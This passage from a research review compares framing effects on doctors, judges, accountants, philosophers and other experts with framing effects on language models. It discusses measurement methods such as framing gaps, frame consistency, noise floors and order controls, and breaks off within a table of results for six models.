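| Senior physicians | 0.85 | 0.79 |

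The doctors were about equally accurate under both wordings, while the relatives did no better than chance when asked about death. Even the relatives' two scores have overlapping uncertainty ranges, and the senior group had only five physicians.

The score also measures only whether forecasters ranked the patients correctly. If asking about death had made every doctor 10 points more pessimistic about every patient, the order and the score would have stayed the same, but some patients might have lost the chance of further treatment. The study therefore shows that doctors can rank real patients well under either wording, but not that the wording left their estimates unchanged.

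Awanzo and Thompson (2025), in *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, reviewed 16 articles on emergency and intensive care and listed framing among the most frequently identified biases. But only three of the articles discussed framing, and none of the three measured how much wording changed decisions. One found examples of framing in 5 of 10 interviews with doctors about blood transfusions for trauma patients. Another observed it among physicians making end-of-life decisions, and the third discussed how the presentation and order of information might affect parents and clinicians deciding about extremely premature babies.

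### A yardstick for doctors

The following results come from doctors who read strictly equivalent descriptions of imaginary cases.

| Doctors | Answer counted | Share under each wording | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians in the 1982 lung-cancer study | Choose surgery | Survival 84%, mortality 50% | 34 points |
| American internists | Recommend preventive breast removal | Survival 46%, mortality 64% | 18 points |
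| American internists | Order a smear test within two years | Percentage 63%, frequency 79% | 17 points |
| Doctors in Geneva | Rate the new drug better | Survival 52%, mortality 68% | 17 points |
| American internists | Prefer raloxifene | Gains 42%, losses 27% | 15 points |

A reasonable benchmark for doctors is therefore a framing gap of 15 to 35 points. The lower end deserves more weight because the largest figure comes from a table that many readers add up wrongly, while the Geneva result has the largest sample and the simplest figures. Even so, only about 240 doctors read each version in Geneva, so the true gap there could be anywhere from about 8 to 25 points. The gap can also fall below the benchmark range, since some groups of doctors showed no effect on some questions, and publication bias may have hidden other null results.

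## How much does wording move judges?

Framing effects are harder to test in judges than in doctors, because few lawsuits depend on a number like a survival rate, which researchers can restate as a death rate without changing the facts. Most experiments on judges change what happened to someone as well as the wording, so the two versions can differ in ways that a court might properly consider.

In *Gains, Losses, and Judges*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2018) report eight experiments with 1,186 judges, most of them American trial judges. They handed out a questionnaire of three to five short, invented cases at judges' training conferences before giving a talk. The talks had vague titles such as "judicial decisionmaking", so the judges didn't know what the researchers were testing. For each case, the researchers randomly gave each judge either a gain version, in which someone missed out on a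 benefit, or a loss version, in which someone lost something. Nearly everyone at the conferences took part, whereas few of the American internists replied to their survey.

| Case | Judges who answered | Answer counted | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy plans | 109 | Choose the sure plan | 92% | 73% |
| Vaccine design | 201 | Sure option was appropriate | 91% | 74% |
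| Consultant's pay | 40 | Pay was unfair | 0% | 45% |
| Mistaken sale | 49 | Cancel the sale | 41% | 82% |
| Age discrimination | 143 | Find for the plaintiff | 14% | 30% |
| Water rights | 202 | Uphold the agency | 87% | 76% |
| Lost eyesight | 190 | Median award | $1.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Broken contract | 245 | Average award | $10,400 | $8,000 |

The broken contract gave the weakest result. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 6% of the time, just above the usual cutoff of 5%.

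### Debts and vaccines

The bankruptcy case has the same structure as the disease problem, with dollars in place of lives. The judge had to approve one of two plans for a struggling home-supply business. Liquidating it immediately would leave its creditors $600,000 short. In the gain version, Plan A would pay $200,000 of the debt for certain, and in the loss version it would leave $400,000 unpaid. Plan B offered a one-third chance of paying everything and a two-thirds chance of paying nothing. The versions are strictly equivalent if the whole debt is $600,000, which the case implies but does not state. The framing gap was 18.5 points, even though the participants were all bankruptcy judges, who weigh such risks in their work.

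In the vaccine case, a drug company had chosen a vaccine that would save 200 of 600 people over one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. Judges had to say which choice was appropriate, and their answers differed by 17 points between the gain and loss versions. The options were equivalent in both versions, but the plaintiffs complained in the gain version that 400 more people could have lived, and in the loss version they spoke of leaving 400 people to die. The harsher accusation may therefore explain some of the gap.

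Rachlinski and Wistrich could not rule out that some judges read "$200,000" as "at least $200,000". That reading did not explain the whole gap in the disease problem, and it probably doesn't explain the whole gap here.

### When the facts change too

The other six cases keep the amount of money or harm roughly the same but change the events. The case closest to a restatement involves a consultant whose contract promised him a "fair salary" after the first year. The company then either cut his pay by 7% when there was no inflation or raised it by 5% when inflation was 12%. The raise leaves him with 1.05 / 1.12, or 93.75%, of his former purchasing power, a real loss of 6.25% instead of 7%. That small difference can hardly explain why 9 of 20 judges called the cut unfair and none of 20 objected to the raise.

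However, the case said the inflation was local, and Rachlinski and Wistrich acknowledge that some judges may have had the low national rate in mind. Compared with that rate, the 5% raise was a real improvement. With only 20 judges per version, the true gap could be anywhere from about 20 to 66 points.

In the mistaken sale, two collectors confused a video game worth $38,000 with a common one worth $1. Either the seller let the valuable game go for $1 or the buyer paid $38,000 for the common one, and the one who lost out asked the court to cancel the sale. The legal rule on shared mistakes is the same for buyers and sellers, but judges were twice as likely to cancel the sale for the buyer. Rachlinski and Wistrich admit that some judges may have suspected the seller of misrepresenting the common game by putting it among expensive ones. The seller who wants his game back also set the price himself,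 whereas the buyer relied on a price set by someone else, and a judge could reasonably think this affects who should bear the cost of the mistake.

Judges had more reason to treat the two versions of the age discrimination case alike, because the law forbids discrimination in both hiring and firing. In one version, a 61-year-old man was the only one of five applicants a college turned down. In the other, he was the only one of five employees it laid off. In both, the other four were under 30, and a supervisor had written beside his name, "Energy? Understanding of today's college students?" Judges had to decide whether age was a substantial or motivating factor, and twice as many said it was when he had been laid off as when he had been turned down.

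The note might mean something different when the supervisor had seen the employee's work. Rachlinski and Wistrich reply that this difference should have made judges more suspicious in the hiring case, where the supervisor had little besides stereotypes to judge by. That is a good answer to one objection, but the evidence in the two versions still isn't identical. The plaintiff won only 10 of 69 hiring decisions and 22 of 74 firing decisions, so a few different votes would have changed the result noticeably.

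In the eyesight case, a hospital negligently infected a man during eye surgery. In one version he had been blind for four years and the operation would have restored his sight, while in the other he could still see fairly well and the infection blinded him. In both, the hospital admitted that without its error he would probably have had normal vision for the rest of his life. Rachlinski and Wistrich accept that losing sight can be more distressing than failing to regain it, because someone who has been blind for years has had time to adapt. They tried to remove this difference by describing the same adjustment and depression in both versions.

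The effect was less clear than the medians of $1.5 million and $2.5 million suggest. The average awards were closer, at about $4.2 million and $5 million, and in both versions the middle half of the awards ran from $1 million to $5 million. The difference was statistically significant in one test and just short of significance in another.

In the water case, a state agency facing a drought withdrew a developer's rights to water for new housing and a golf course. More judges upheld the decision when the developer held only an option to buy the water than when he had already bought it and would get a refund. In both versions, he ended up with his money and no water. But Rachlinski and Wistrich point out that an option holder might never have bought the water, so judges may have thought he had less to lose.

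These six results show that judges tend to protect people from losses more than they help them make gains. They don't show that judges contradict themselves about the same facts, because in most of these cases a careful judge could defend both answers. Rachlinski and Wistrich acknowledge that the law may be right to follow common intuitions, such as feeling more sympathy for people who lose a job than for applicants who don't get one. The cases were also very short, so judges had to guess at many points on which a real trial would supply evidence.

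### Settlements and arbitrators

An earlier experiment asked judges for advice instead of a ruling. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested federal magistrate judges for five common errors of judgment, including framing. The legal news site Above the Law reports that they tested 167 judges.

The case was a copyright dispute over $200,000. The plaintiff had a 50% chance of winning, and going to trial would cost each side $50,000 in legal fees. Half the judges considered whether the plaintiff should accept $60,000, and half considered whether the defendant should agree to pay $140,000. In thousands of dollars, the expected results of a trial were:

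plaintiff: 0.5 × 200 − 50 = 50

defendant: −0.5 × 200 − 50 = −150

Each offer was therefore $10,000 better than the average result of a trial. Yet only 40% of judges thought the plaintiff should settle, and 25% thought the defendant should. The 15-point gap fits the idea that people gamble to avoid a sure loss. But the two versions presented opposite sides of the case rather than the same choice in different words, and the plaintiff didn't face a pure gain, because losing at trial would leave him $50,000 out of pocket.

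Framing had a larger effect on 38 administrative law judges in New York City, who assessed the fairness of a rent-payment system. 47% of the judges called the system unfair when tenants had to pay a $50 surcharge for using a credit card, but 5% did when tenants received a $50 discount for paying in cash. About 19 judges saw each version, so those percentages represent roughly nine judges and one judge. The question was also about fairness in general, with no law to apply.

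Arbitrators, whom the parties to a dispute often choose for their expertise, seem to do no better than judges. Helm, Wistrich and Rachlinski (2016), in *Are Arbitrators Human?*, tested elite commercial arbitrators for framing and two other errors and found that they performed about as well as judges. In the mistaken sale experiment, the arbitrators, like the judges, favored the disappointed buyer. *Inside the Arbitrator's Mind* (Franck, van Aaken and colleagues, 2017) found that framing also influenced international arbitrators. Overall, these arbitrators did at least as well as the national judges in earlier research, though the researchers warn that direct comparisons are difficult.

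### Does legal training help?

Of the eight experiments, the one about a broken contract gives the best sign that training helps. In it, a flooring company abandoned a $12,000 job, either because rising costs would have turned its profit into a $1,000 loss or because another customer offered it $1,000 more profit. The customer missed a $20,000 bonus but saved the $12,000, so he was $8,000 worse off, plus any harm to his reputation. The company's motive doesn't change that loss, and contract law normally compensates the customer without punishing the company. Judges still awarded an average of $2,400 more when the company had left for a better offer.

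Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman, who devised the original problem, had found a stronger reaction among lay people. Judges may have reacted less strongly because they knew that damages should be based on the customer's loss. But the comparison is loose, because the lay participants imagined themselves as the victims and did not set damages as a court would. The law also excuses some companies that face extreme and unexpected costs, but not those that find better-paid work. The loss here was far too small to qualify, but it may have reminded judges of that rule.

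In both the eyesight and water cases, there was no clear difference between how experienced and newer judges responded to the frame.

More recent evidence is more encouraging. In *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis*, van Aaken and Sarel (2022) compared how administrative judges, law students and other students applied proportionality analysis, a structured test that many courts use to decide whether a measure is constitutional. They varied the wording of cases to nudge readers toward supporting or opposing the measure. In the 2025 version of the paper, they report that the wording had minimal influence on the judges, which they attribute to legal expertise and professional experience. The structure of the test may also have helped, since the same judges remained open to other biases in decisions that did not involve proportionality.

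This is a different kind of framing from the bankruptcy case, so the result doesn't overturn the earlier ones, but it does suggest that judges can resist slanted wording when the law gives them definite steps to follow. In *Biases in legal decision-making*, Teichman, Zamir and Ritov (2023) summarize similarly mixed findings from earlier research on judges and juries, in which legal training and experience sometimes made people less susceptible to biases but often did not.

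Law students are a poor substitute for judges in studies of this question. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same detailed case to 31 federal judges and 91 students at elite American law schools. The students' decisions followed the law and not their sympathies, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. The experiment did not test framing and included few judges, but it gives little reason to assume that judges would do better just because the cases were longer and more realistic.

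### Real courts

Legal rules often treat losses as more serious than missed gains. For example, the US Supreme Court has stopped the federal government from penalizing states that fail to pass a law, but has let it withhold highway funds from states that refuse to raise the drinking age. The Court also requires a hearing before officials take away someone's benefits, but has not extended this protection to new applicants. Rachlinski and Wistrich think framing may have shaped such rules, but they concede that most have other possible explanations. For instance, someone who already receives a benefit has usually shown that they qualify for it.

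A courtroom also has safeguards that a questionnaire lacks, since each side can describe the case in its own way. Rachlinski and Wistrich doubt that the two descriptions will cancel out. At least one side has no lawyer in about a third of cases, and judges decide some requests, such as search warrants, after hearing only one side. Lawyers are also at least as vulnerable to framing as judges, according to *Gains and Losses*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, so they may not notice when a case needs a different description. Seeing both frames probably still helps. When Stanovich and West showed people both versions of the disease problem in 1998, most chose consistently, and 31% changed their choice between the two.

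How far court procedure protects judges is still uncertain. In *Judicial Decision-Making*, a survey of the experimental evidence, Engel (2022) treats this as a question for research, along with whether judges are less biased because they decide on behalf of other people. The eight experiments can't answer the first question because each judge worked alone from a single account.

### A yardstick for judges

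Only the bankruptcy and vaccine cases have gain and loss versions close enough to strictly equivalent to provide a benchmark. Across the two cases, 141 of 154 judges (92%) favored the sure option in the gain frame, and 115 of 156 (74%) did in the loss frame. The framing gap is about 18 points (plausibly 10 to 26), close to the 17 points among doctors in Geneva. The gaps of more than 40 points in the pay and sale cases come from small groups reading about different events. Those gaps can be compared with those of language models ruling on similarly retold cases, but they don't measure how often judges contradict themselves.

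Wording seems to have moved judges at least as much as ordinary people, even though the benchmark is slightly below the 22 points typical of ordinary people on problems like the original. Judges were more cautious, and most preferred the sure option in both frames, which left less room for the percentage to move. Their odds of choosing it fell from about 11 to 1 in the gain frame to about 3 to 1 in the loss frame, a factor of nearly four. Among ordinary people, the odds fell from about 1.7 to 1 to 0.7 to 1, a factor of about two and a half.

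## Do more training and experience shrink the effect in people?

Wording affected doctors and judges about as much as it affected lay people, but this doesn't show whether more training or experience would have helped. That question is the human version of whether larger models are less sensitive to framing. *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports that Kühberger found no significant difference in effect size between groups of participants in his 1998 meta-analysis. Since then, researchers have found larger effects in one group of experts, smaller effects in another, and no clear difference in several more.

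### Intelligence agents

Reyna, Chick and colleagues (2014), in *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, gave American intelligence agents, college students and older adults 30 risky choices in gain and loss frames. The agents showed larger framing effects than the students and were more confident in their answers. The older adults, whom the researchers had selected to resemble the students, were generally about as sensitive to the frame as the students and less sensitive than the agents.

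Jarrett (2013), in *Intelligence agents more prone to irrational decision making than students*, reports that the study compared only 36 agents, 16% of whom did administrative work, with 63 students and 54 other adults. People who join an intelligence service may also differ from students in ways unrelated to experience. The study shows that experienced professionals can be more sensitive to framing than novices, but not that their experience was the cause.

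### Fuzzy-trace theory

The psychologist Valerie Reyna explains the result with fuzzy-trace theory, which she helped develop. According to the theory, people store both the exact words and numbers of a problem (the verbatim form) and the simple meaning they take from them (the gist). Adults tend to decide using the simplest gist, and turn to finer detail only when that gist doesn't distinguish the options.

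In the disease problem, the simplest distinction is between some people and none. In the gain frame, the sure program saves some people, while the gamble might save none, so the sure program looks better. In the loss frame, some people die under the sure program, while the gamble might result in no deaths, so the gamble looks better. The exact numbers don't change this preference, because both programs have the same expected outcome.

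Prospect theory and fuzzy-trace theory predict the same choices when the gamble is fully described, but they disagree when part of it is left out. If the gain version mentions the one-third chance of saving 600 people but not the two-thirds chance of saving nobody, prospect theory predicts no change, because it gives an outcome of zero a value of zero. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that the framing effect should disappear, because the contrast between saving some people and saving none is gone. DeKay adds that leaving out the chance of saving 600 instead should make the effect stronger. *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased* (Reyna, Roue and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which people often became indifferent between the options when the zero outcome was missing, as fuzzy-trace theory predicts.

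The theory also holds that people rely more on gist as they grow up and as they gain experience in a field. *When Irrational Biases Are Smart* (Reyna, 2018) describes experiments that showed children the odds on spinners and used real toys as prizes. Young children chose roughly by expected value. Older children increasingly treated getting five toys and giving back two as a loss, even though they ended up with three.

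Reyna accepts that framing effects are not justifiable but considers them a by-product of relying on gist, which she sees as a useful way of thinking. She reports that adolescents and adults who showed the usual framing effect took fewer unhealthy risks in everyday life. This finding is a correlation and concerns risks such as unprotected sex, so it is weak evidence on whether relying on gist helps an expert at work.

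### Accountants

Accountants are a good test of whether skill with numbers protects people from framing effects. Reyna and colleagues compared 259 certified public accountants, who had practiced for an average of 11 years, with 648 students. Each person answered two problems, one about a disease and one about business, with one in a gain frame and the other in a loss frame. The instructions said that every number was exact.

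Among the accountants, 42% took the gamble in the gain frame and 78% in the loss frame, a gap of 36 points. The students' figures were 30% and 65%, a gap of 35 points. The accountants were more willing to gamble overall, but the frame shifted both groups' choices by about the same amount. The gap was slightly smaller for the business problem than for the disease problem, for students as much as for accountants, so professional knowledge doesn't explain the difference between the problems.

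Participants who did better on the cognitive reflection test were not consistently less affected by framing. The test consists of three short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The framing gap was 19 points among students who solved none of the puzzles and 44 points among those who solved all three. Accountants showed no steady pattern. Their gap was 56 points for those who solved two puzzles and 25 points for those who solved three, but each score group had fewer than 100 accountants, so chance may explain much of the difference.

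The results support the claim that experts rely on gist despite their skill with numbers. They give less support to the idea that experience makes framing effects larger, because the accountants' gap was no larger than the students'.

### Philosophers who knew the problem

Philosophers have more practice than accountants at noticing when two descriptions mean the same thing, and many already know the disease problem. Schwitzgebel and Cushman surveyed 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They used a version of the disease problem and a similar problem about a nuclear meltdown.

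On the first problem they saw, 32% of philosophers took the gamble when the options were worded in terms of lives saved, and 79% took it when they were worded in terms of deaths. This 47-point gap was slightly larger than the 40-point gap among the other academics (43% and 83%), but the difference was not significant.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to reflect before answering. They encouraged this group to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds. These participants typically spent 77 seconds on the first problem, versus 45 for the others, but their framing effect was no smaller.

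Philosophers who said they were familiar with framing effects were no less sensitive to the frame either. They made up 62% of the sample, and the 13% who claimed expertise in framing effects were no less sensitive. Only about 65 philosophers claimed expertise, so the study could have missed a modest reduction in their sensitivity.

The philosophers were also inconsistent about a dilemma from their own field, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. Participants judged both diverting the boxcar onto a track where it would kill one person and pushing or dropping someone into its path. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the two actions as equally good or bad when diverting came first, compared with 56% when it came second. This is an effect of order rather than wording, but it is further evidence that expertise in a problem doesn't guarantee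 a stable answer to it.

The framing gap shrank when participants went on to answer the other problem in the opposite frame, with choices in both groups moving closer to an even split. Schwitzgebel and Cushman treat this as another bias, because the order of the problems shouldn't matter. But some participants may have noticed the similarity and tried to be consistent. The gap didn't narrow among the accountants, which Reyna and colleagues attribute to their two problems being about different subjects. People seem to correct themselves when they notice that two problems match, but a person who sees only one frame can't make that comparison.

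### Economists and a conference fee

More senior economists appeared less susceptible to framing in a field experiment on experimental economists. In *Are experimental economists prone to framing effects?*, Gächter, Orzen and colleagues (2009) studied 120 people who had submitted papers to a 2006 conference in Nottingham. Half received an email about a "discounted" fee available until July 10, and the other half received one about a "penalty" for registering later. The fee difference was $50 in both cases, and the participants did not know they were in an experiment.

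| Participants | Registered early: discount email | Registered early: penalty email | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 junior researchers | 67% | 93% | 26 points |
| 75 senior researchers | 88% | 81% | 7 points, in the other direction |

The difference among the seniors could easily be due to chance. Among the juniors, who were mostly or entirely PhD students paying a reduced fee, six of the 18 who received the discount email registered late, compared with two of the 27 who received the penalty email. That difference was statistically significant, but it would not have been if one more person in the discount group had registered early.

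Even if the contrast is real, experience may not explain it. An extra $50 matters more to a student than to a professor, especially if a university pays the professor's fee. Gächter and colleagues controlled for sex and for whether participants worked in Europe, but not for income or who paid the fee.

Another possibility is that the seniors had less to learn from the wording. A student might take "penalty" as a sign that the organizers expect everyone to register early, but someone who has attended many conferences already knows that fees usually rise after a deadline. The seniors would then resemble the basketball experts, who had less need to guess.

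### Traders and golfers

Traders and professional golfers have years of practice, quick feedback and money at stake. The studies of these two groups tested loss aversion, which is related to framing because it also depends on a reference point. But neither study compared strictly equivalent descriptions, so we can't use their results to estimate the size of a framing effect.

Haigh and List (2005), in *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, recruited 54 people from the trading floor of the Chicago Board of Trade and 64 students. In each of nine rounds, participants could bet up to 100 units, with a one-third chance of gaining 2.5 times the bet and a two-thirds chance of losing it. Some bet and saw the result one round at a time. Others chose a single bet for three rounds and then saw the combined result.

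On average the bet is worth taking, but it may not feel that way to someone who gives losses a weight of λ. For each unit bet in a single round, the value is

(1/3)(2.5) − (2/3)λ

which is positive only if λ is below 1.25. Over three rounds, the possible results are a gain of 7.5, 4 or 0.5 units, or a loss of 3, with probabilities of 1/27, 6/27, 12/27 and 8/27. If the person considers only the total, the value is

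(1/27)(7.5) + (6/27)(4) + (12/27)(0.5) − (8/27)(3λ)

which is positive if λ is below about 1.56. A person whose λ lies between these limits would refuse the bet one round at a time but accept three rounds together. Economists call this myopic loss aversion, because it comes from evaluating results over too short a period.

The professionals showed the effect more strongly than the students, the opposite of what Haigh and List had expected. The professionals bet about 75 units when they saw combined results and 45 when they saw each result, while the students bet 62.5 and 51. However, people who saw the combined results of three rounds also couldn't change their bet after each round, so the two versions differed in more than presentation. *Myopic Loss Aversion*, an article on behavioraleconomics.com, reports that a later field experiment also found the pattern in professional traders.

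In golf, the reference point is par, the expected number of strokes for a hole. Tournaments rank players by total strokes, so a saved stroke counts the same on any hole. Pope and Schweitzer (2011), in *Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse?*, analyzed more than 2.5 million putts and found evidence of loss aversion even among the best players. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, golfers miss chances to finish one stroke under par because they are afraid of finishing one over.

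### When does expertise help?

Traders and golfers get quick, clear feedback and are still averse to losses, so such feedback is not enough by itself. The reason may be that it doesn't show them their own inconsistency. A golfer sees at once whether the ball went in, but not whether he would have hit it harder if the same putt had been for par. Likewise, an agent who decides under one frame never finds out what she would have chosen under the other. None of these studies tested whether showing people their own inconsistency would reduce the effect.

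The accountants also showed the framing effect despite knowing how to calculate expected value, but the disease problem is a poor test of whether that knowledge helps, because both programs have the same expected value. Reyna and colleagues gave the accountants another choice in which the expected values differed. They could take $1 million for certain or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The gamble was worth $390,000 more on average, but 45% of the accountants turned it down. That may be sensible caution, but it shows that people who can calculate an expected value don't necessarily decide by it.

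Restating the problem would be a more useful method. *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect* proposes that people who are good with numbers are more likely to do this unprompted, for example by turning 74% correct on an exam into 26% incorrect. If the accountants did so, it didn't reduce their framing gap. Requiring people to follow a procedure may work better than leaving them to use a skill on their own. That would fit the finding that wording barely affected the decisions of judges who applied a structured legal test, but the researchers did not compare those judges with others who decided the same cases without the test.

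The evidence on familiarity depends on what people were familiar with. Philosophers knew the disease problem from their reading, but that didn't reduce the effect. The senior economists had probably made the decision itself many times, when registering for conferences. The accountants' business problem falls somewhere in between, because about 80% of them worked mainly in auditing or tax, where they would seldom choose between a sure loss and a gamble.

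Whether a choice involves risk may also matter. Haigh and List suggest that experience removes errors more easily from choices without risk. The conference fee involved no risk, whereas the agents, accountants and philosophers all chose between a sure outcome and a gamble. But the doctors in Geneva only compared two drugs, and they were as sensitive to the wording as patients were.

More of these results fit a narrower explanation, that experience helps when it supplies a fact people would otherwise guess from the wording. The senior economists knew how conference fees work, and the basketball experts knew what a good shooting record looks like. The Geneva doctors had no experience of an imaginary drug, and expertise cannot supply the fact missing from the disease problem. Of these studies, only the basketball study was designed to test this explanation.

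## How is a framing effect measured in a language model?

In most framing experiments, each person sees only one version of a problem, because anyone who has seen both may notice that they describe the same choice. A language model doesn't remember earlier conversations unless its developer has added a memory feature. Researchers can therefore give the same model both versions in separate conversations, as often as they like, and check directly whether its answers contradict each other.

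Researchers need to ask a model each question more than once because the same input can produce different answers. The program that runs a model usually picks each word fragment at random, according to the probabilities the model computes. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0, the program always picks the most probable fragment.

### Five patients and two wordings

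Suppose a model advises five patients on whether to have an operation. For each patient, a researcher states the survival rate in one prompt and the equivalent death rate in another, and runs each prompt ten times. These answers are invented:

| Patient | First answer, survival | First answer, mortality | Yes in 10 runs, survival | Yes in 10 runs, mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 10 | 9 |
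| 2 | Yes | Uncertain | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | Yes | No | 9 | 2 |
| 4 | Uncertain | No | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | No | Yes | 1 | 6 |

Across all five patients, the model's answer is yes in 30 of 50 runs (60%) in the gain frame and 20 of 50 (40%) in the loss frame, so the framing gap is 20 percentage points.

Two other measures compare the answers patient by patient. Applied to the first answers of N patients, they are:

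category change = (patients whose answer differs between frames) / N = 4/5 = 80%

direct reversal = (patients whose answer moves between yes and no) / N = 2/5 = 40%

Only patient 1 gets the same first answer both times. Patients 3 and 5 get opposite advice, and the answers for patients 2 and 4 change to or from "uncertain".

Frame consistency uses all ten runs. If pᵢ is the share of runs in which patient i gets a yes, then:

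frame consistency = 1 − (1/N) Σ |pᵢ(gain) − pᵢ(loss)| = 1 − (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.5)/5 = 0.6

A score of 1 means the frame made no difference to any patient's share. Here the average shift is 40 points, twice the framing gap, because patient 5's share moved in the opposite direction from the others and partly offset them in the gap.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), a study of risky choices by 20 models, uses the same name for a different formula. Its loss versions turn each prize into a loss of the same size, so the option with the better average result in one frame has the worse average result in the other. The formula therefore replaces p(loss) with 1 − p(loss). Someone who prefers a sure $3,500 to an 80% chance of $5,000, and then prefers an 80% chance of losing $5,000 to a sure loss of $3,500, gets a perfect score. Prospect theory predicts this same pattern,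 so a high score is weak evidence of description invariance.

A frame can also shift a model's probabilities without changing its answer. *Framing Matters* (2026) measures this by adding up how much each answer's probability changes. If a model goes from 90% yes and 10% no to 60% yes and 40% no, its most likely answer is still yes, but the total change is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

### The noise floor

Chance alone can produce a category change. If a model is equally likely to answer yes or no under both wordings, its answers will differ in half of all matched pairs, even though the wording has no effect. Chance also lowers frame consistency. With ten runs per prompt, the same model would score about 0.82 on average instead of 1. Chance makes the framing gap less precise but doesn't bias it in either direction.

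The control is to measure the noise floor, which is how often a model disagrees with itself on exactly the same input:

noise floor = (pairs of runs on the same input that disagree) / (all such pairs)

If we count only whether each answer in the invented table was yes, pairs of runs from the same frame disagree 27% of the time, which is the noise floor. Pairs from opposite frames disagree 45% of the time, so the wording accounts for about 18 points of disagreement beyond chance. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for high-stakes advice in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* and found 7% disagreement within a frame and 34% across frames.

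*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that studies that collect only one answer per prompt can mistake random variation for an effect of the prompt. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the problem. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini produced distinct texts in about 24% of runs at that setting, and a small Llama model did so in about 9%. Two texts can differ and still recommend the same thing, so these figures don't measure how often decisions change. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), small variations in the computation matter most for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all near 0 or 1. A model's answers are therefore likely to vary most when the decision is close.

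### Order and answer format

Models often favor an option because of its position or the letter that labels it. If a template lists the sure option first in the gain frame and second in the loss frame, a preference for whatever comes first will look like a framing effect. Randomizing the order prevents this, but it can also hide cases where a model's answer doesn't depend on the question's content.

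Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, asked nine models to choose between two options in 18 dilemmas, and swapped the letters A and B in half the runs. Claude Opus 4.8 favored the same letter in both orders on 11 of the 18 dilemmas, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on all 18. A model that always answers "B" picks each option half the time when the order is random, so it would show a framing gap of zero in any experiment. With reasoning enabled, the share of dilemmas on which the model favored the same letter in both orders fell to 22% for both models. Won and colleagues recommend reporting this share alongside the results. It should be compared with a baseline, since a model with no preference would favor the same letter in both orders on about a third of the dilemmas by chance.

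Whether a model favors the first or last option can also depend on the answer format. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports order effects, mostly in GPT-5 mini, that favored the first option when the model restated its view freely and the last option when it had to answer yes or no. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), switching between fixed choices, rating scales and free text often reversed the ranking of three small models. Neither study tested framing, but their results are a good reason to use the same answer format in both frames and to repeat the test in another format before ranking models.

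An "uncertain" option creates a related problem because it lets a model change its answer without reversing its advice, as with patients 2 and 4. If the researcher forced a yes or no, those changes might disappear or become direct reversals. Evidence on neutral options in general is mixed. When *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) removed the neutral point from a scale about the value of lives in different countries, the resulting ranking of countries became much stronger. But *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that adding a neutral answer to tests of social bias rarely changed the results by more than 5 points. The safest control is to run the test with and without the option, and to report category changes and direct reversals separately.

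### Famous problems

Training data contain many accounts of the disease problem and its usual result. A model might therefore reproduce the published pattern because it has learned how participants answer, or treat the two wordings as equivalent because the training data explain that they are.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) separated some of these possibilities using gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The framing gap was 2 points when the prompt presented the disease problem as a routine task. It rose to 62 points when the prompt named the experiment, and reached 79 with an invented non-medical problem. The model can't just have been repeating the textbook percentages, since the gap was larger on new material. It may have learned the general rule that people in framing experiments avoid risk when options are described as gains and seek it when they are described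 as losses.

The 2-point gap isn't clear evidence of invariance either. Without the label, the model chose the sure option almost every time in both frames, which could hide an effect of the wording. Bose also used only one scenario of each kind. A better test would use many new scenarios, never mention framing, and vary the options until the model's choices are less one-sided.

Researchers also need to present each frame in a separate conversation. If both appear in one prompt, the model can compare them and make its answers match, as some people do. That would test whether it recognizes equivalence when it sees both versions, but a doctor consulting it will usually give it only one.

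### Six models and seven cards

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, applied several of these controls to 11,519 choices. The six models answered without a reasoning stage, and none is among the newest. Each of the four scenarios put at risk either 600 units, such as people or hectares of forest, or $600,000 in a fund. The safe option kept a third for certain, and the gamble kept everything or nothing. Two scenarios gave the gamble a one-in-three chance of success, and two gave a range of 10% to 50%.

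The original outbreak and fund scenarios used gain wording, while the storm and wildfire scenarios used loss wording. With only these versions, a model that gambles more readily with trees than with people would seem to show a framing effect. Chandramouli and Gernand therefore added a mirrored version of each scenario in the opposite frame. They also wrote two paraphrases of each original, randomized the order of the options, and ran every combination 30 times in new conversations at a temperature of 1.

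A model chose either without any information cards or after reading up to two, three or four of seven cards on matters such as cost, timing and the worst case. The table gives the framing gap, which is the difference between the two frames, in percentage points, in how often the safe option was chosen. Every topic counts equally in both frames.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
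|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
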